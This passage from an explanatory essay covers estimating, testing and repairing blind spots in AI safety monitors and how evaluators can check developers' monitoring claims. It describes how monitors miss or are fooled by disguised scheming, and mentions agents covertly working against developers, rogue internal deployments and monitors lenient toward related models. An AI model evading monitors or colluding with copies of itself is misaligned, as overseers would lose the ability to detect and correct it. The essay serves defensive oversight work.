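The tester can also use the share of errors that are one of a kind to decide when to stop. If the search uses 50 labels to find each error and the share is 30%, finding a new blind spot takes about 50 / 0.3, or 170 labels. By the time the tester has 200 errors and only five are one of a kind, the share is 2.5% and finding a new blind spot takes about 2,000 labels. The operator can set a limit beforehand on the number of labels per new blind spot. Serious harms justify a higher limit, so it makes sense to keep a separate count for, say, attempted sabotage.

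The estimate assumes that further errors will turn up in the same way as the earlier ones. Random sampling from steady traffic roughly meets this assumption, but a bandit search doesn't, because it keeps returning to regions where it has already found errors. If the tester adds 100 more examples of the most common kinds to the original list, the estimate drops from 30% to 15%, even though the tester has learned nothing new about the errors that remain. The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts errors into kinds. It is 100% if every error counts as its own kind and zero if they all count as one, so the tester should set the sorting rules before counting.

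Good–Turing gives a share of errors and not a number of blind spots. The missing 30% could come from three large blind spots or 300 tiny ones. To estimate the number, a tester can run two separate searches and use capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For blind spots, the formula is

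total ≈ (found by search A × found by search B) / found by both

Suppose search A finds 20 blind spots, search B finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. Search A found 6 of B's 15, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all blind spots, the estimated total is 20 / 0.4 = 50. Together the searches found 29 different blind spots, so about 21 remain.

This is a rough figure because the overlap is small. With four blind spots in common, the estimate would be 75, and with nine it would be 33.

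Capture–recapture also assumes that the searches are independent, so that a blind spot found by one search is no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Searchers who think alike break this assumption. A monitor might have 50 conspicuous blind spots and 200 obscure ones. If search A finds 40% of the conspicuous ones, search B finds 30% of them, and neither finds any of the obscure ones, then on average they will find 20 and 15, with 6 in common. The estimate will be 50 when the true total is 250.

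Two language models trained on similar text could easily find the same blind spots, so an estimate from two such searches is better read as a minimum. Pairing a language model with human searchers should help, but the searches can also be too different. If the people looked only at Spanish messages and the model only at English ones, their lists would not overlap and the formula would give no estimate.

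### Planting blind spots to test the search

Neither estimate reveals blind spots that every search overlooks. An operator can test for these more directly by planting some blind spots and seeing whether the search finds them. Researchers do this in benchmarks for slice discovery, but the result is more relevant to an operator if the test uses its own monitor, logs and labellers.

A colleague who isn't involved in the search picks, say, ten kinds of harmful record and makes a test copy of the monitor that confidently passes them. The simplest way is to add a few lines of code that replace the monitor's score with a low one for any record on a hidden list. The colleague also adds examples of each kind to the logs. The tester then searches with the usual budget, without knowing what the colleague planted.

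If the tester finds seven of the ten planted blind spots, the search probably finds around 70% of blind spots like these, although with only ten planted, the 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%. If the same search also found 14 real blind spots, there may be about 14 / 0.7 = 20 real ones in all.

*Announcing Watcher Live*, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, describes a way to make realistic examples. Apollo took real agent sessions and inserted failures of a chosen severity. It uses the resulting dataset, which covers 1,965 tool calls (steps in which an agent uses a program or a service) from 900 sessions, to measure how well monitors detect failures. A tester could use the same kind of data to measure how well a search works, by making the test copy pass some of the inserted failures.

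This check is limited to blind spots that someone thought of. Planted blind spots also tend to follow a tidy rule, whereas real ones can have vague edges and overlap. A search that recovers 70% of the planted blind spots will therefore probably find a smaller share of the real ones. A low recovery rate is more informative, because a search that finds only two of ten tidy blind spots is unlikely to do better on messy ones.

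Monitor tests that use invented cases have a similar problem. According to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. In the underlying paper, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue that a miss rate on invented cases is evidence about real use only if the tester can also show why the cases are informative. They regard this as an open problem. One difficulty is that artificial transcripts can contain traces of how they were made, such as reasoning about a task that appears nowhere in the agent's visible instructions. Planted blind spots can have such traces too, and a search may find the blind spots only because of them.

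### Choosing a repair

Once a tester has confirmed a blind spot, the operator has four main options. It can retrain the monitor, send that kind of record to human reviewers, add a different kind of monitor, or restrict what the AI system is allowed to do.

Retraining can remove the problem without adding work to each later verdict, but it only helps if the record contains the necessary evidence, such as whether an agent had permission to delete a directory. Retraining can also cause new errors. Karne's guard learned to catch indirect requests but at first flagged many harmless ones with similar wording, and the monitor that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code became worse at catching cheating.

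Attenberg and colleagues warn that training too heavily on a model's biggest mistakes can be catastrophic, just as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from all the others. They also point out that boosting methods, which give extra weight to the cases a model currently gets wrong, have been very successful. So there is no general rule for how much weight the misses should get, and the developer has to test several mixtures of training examples on material from outside the blind spot.

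Some recent evidence suggests that retraining can help. In *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) trained a transcript monitor on cases of concealed scheming (covert behaviour by a model that works against its developers) that it had missed. They then had several other language models rewrite transcripts that both the old and the new monitor had flagged. The new monitor was substantially harder to fool, including on subjects outside the training data, but its general ability to detect scheming improved only modestly. Someone repairing a blind spot should therefore measure resistance to disguise separately from the ordinary miss rate, because a large gain in one may come with a small gain in the other.

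Human review can start sooner, since it doesn't require a new monitor. The main problem is volume. Suppose a monitor reads a million messages a day, and 5,000 of them fit the description of the blind spot. Of those 5,000, 100 are harmful, and the monitor misses 28 of the harmful ones. At a minute each, reading all 5,000 takes 83 hours a day, which is work for about a dozen full-time reviewers.

Whatever picks out the 5,000 messages is also a classifier that can make mistakes. If it picks out 80% of the harmful messages that the monitor missed, and the reviewers recognise 90% of those they see, they catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the misses, or about 20 of the 28. The other 8 still get through. Reviewers who see mostly harmless messages may also become less careful over time. The operator can check for both problems by slipping in known harmful messages and counting how many reach a reviewer and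 how many the reviewer reports.

Adding a different kind of monitor avoids most of the staffing, but the new monitor may miss the same cases, so it's worth testing it on the confirmed misses before paying for it. Apollo Research recommends several combinations of language models for judging agents' actions, which cost from $0.044 per judgement for a cheap pair to $0.89 for three strong models from different companies. The cheap pair includes GPT-5.4 Nano, which Apollo considers rarely useful as a judge by itself. This fits the earlier evidence that a monitor's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it helps when combined with another.

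An operator can save money by running the extra monitors only on records that fit the blind spot. At $0.89 per record, judging a million records costs $890,000, while judging 5,000 costs $4,450. The saving depends on having a program that picks out the right records. Running the extra monitors on every record removes the need for such a program, but it also produces more false alarms.

Restricting use is the least selective option. In the example, blocking all 5,000 messages would stop the 28 misses but also 4,900 harmless messages, or 175 for every miss prevented. Users whose ordinary work is blocked may switch to an unmonitored tool. For agents, though, a restriction can be quite precise. If a monitor can't distinguish permitted deletions from forbidden ones, the operator can stop the agent from deleting anything outside its own folder. The file system then enforces the rule whether or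 not a monitor classifies the deletion as harmful.

These repairs work on different timescales, so an operator may want more than one. If the harm is serious, the operator could restrict use or start human review immediately, then lift those measures once a retrained monitor has done well on new cases. If the record lacks the needed evidence, the restriction may have to stay until the operator finds a way to log it.

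### Searching again

Any repair to the monitor can create new blind spots, including ones that the last search had ruled out. A sensible minimum is to repeat the random sample and the planted test after every new version, prompt change or threshold change. Operators who rent their monitor from another company should repeat them on a schedule, since they may not hear about every change.

Blind spots can also appear even when the monitor stays the same. People who want to get past it try new approaches, and newer models that behave differently replace the agents it watches. A limit calculated from October's records applies to October's mix of users and agents.

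*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of frontier models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening in newer models, some of them faster than AISI expected when it warned about the trend in May. A search done in the spring may therefore be a poor guide to how well a monitor performs on agents released in the autumn, even if the operator changed nothing else.

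GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that outside evaluators continuously assess how developers monitor internal agents and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A full search every quarter also seems reasonable, but that would be too slow for a developer that replaces its agents every few weeks, unless it also runs a smaller search for each new agent.

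### What a search contributes to a claim about a monitor

Developers want to be able to claim that their monitors work, and outside evaluators need a way to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the developer and try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn applied this to monitoring a developer's internal agents and listed six claims about detection. The first three concern coverage, capability and trust, and a search for blind spots bears on each differently.

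The coverage claim is that monitors are in place everywhere the developer uses agents internally. Searching the monitor's logs can't test this claim, because sessions that no monitor read don't appear in them. If a tenth of sessions bypass the monitor, a clean sample of 3,000 passed sessions is no evidence that the tenth is safe. The evaluator needs an independent list of all agent sessions, perhaps from billing or computing records, to compare with the logs. The random sample should also be drawn from this independent list.

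The capability claim is that monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", roughly, an agent running inside the company but outside its developers' control. A clean random sample is weak evidence for this, because there may have been no such deployment to miss. Realistic test cases are more useful, though Griffin and colleagues raise doubts about whether they resemble real rogue deployments.

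A search can more easily show that the capability claim is false than that it is true. If the monitor confidently passes one recognisable kind of rogue deployment, the claim is wrong as stated, whatever the monitor's average miss rate. The developer can then repair the blind spot or narrow the claim to exclude it. Failing to find a blind spot supports the claim only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed, so the result of the planted test should appear alongside that finding.

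Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, and a model might be more lenient towards agents that are copies or close relatives of itself. Testers can check for this by recording which model each agent uses and comparing the monitor's miss rates on matched misbehaviour by different models. If the monitor misses far more misbehaviour by its own relatives, the developer has a reason not to rely on it to monitor them. The comparison can't show whether the monitor is deliberately ignoring their misbehaviour or just has the same blind spots. Equal miss rates wouldn't show that the monitor can be trusted either, since a monitor that recognised the test could behave well until it ended.

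A developer can usually support only a narrower claim than "our monitor works". The developer might report that a given version of the monitor, at its normal threshold, passed no harmful sessions in a random sample of 3,000 from October. It could add that its search recovered seven of ten planted blind spots and found 14 real ones, that it has repaired 11 of those and restricted the agents' permissions for the other three, and that about 10% of further errors will probably come from blind spots nobody has found. An outsider can check each of these statements and repeat the work the following quarter.

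Some of this outside checking has begun. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Their work will include examining whether models try to subvert control during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that its own monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors themselves.

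Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but objects that they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. For a blind spot search, the most important access is being able to draw records at random from everything the monitor passed. An evaluator who sees only records the developer chose can still find blind spots, but can't use the rule of three to put an upper bound on how many misses remain.

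Publication terms also affect what readers can conclude. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Some secrecy about blind spots is reasonable, because a precise description of one that is still open could help people get past the monitor. A report can omit that description and still give the number of open blind spots, the severity of each, and what the developer has done about them.
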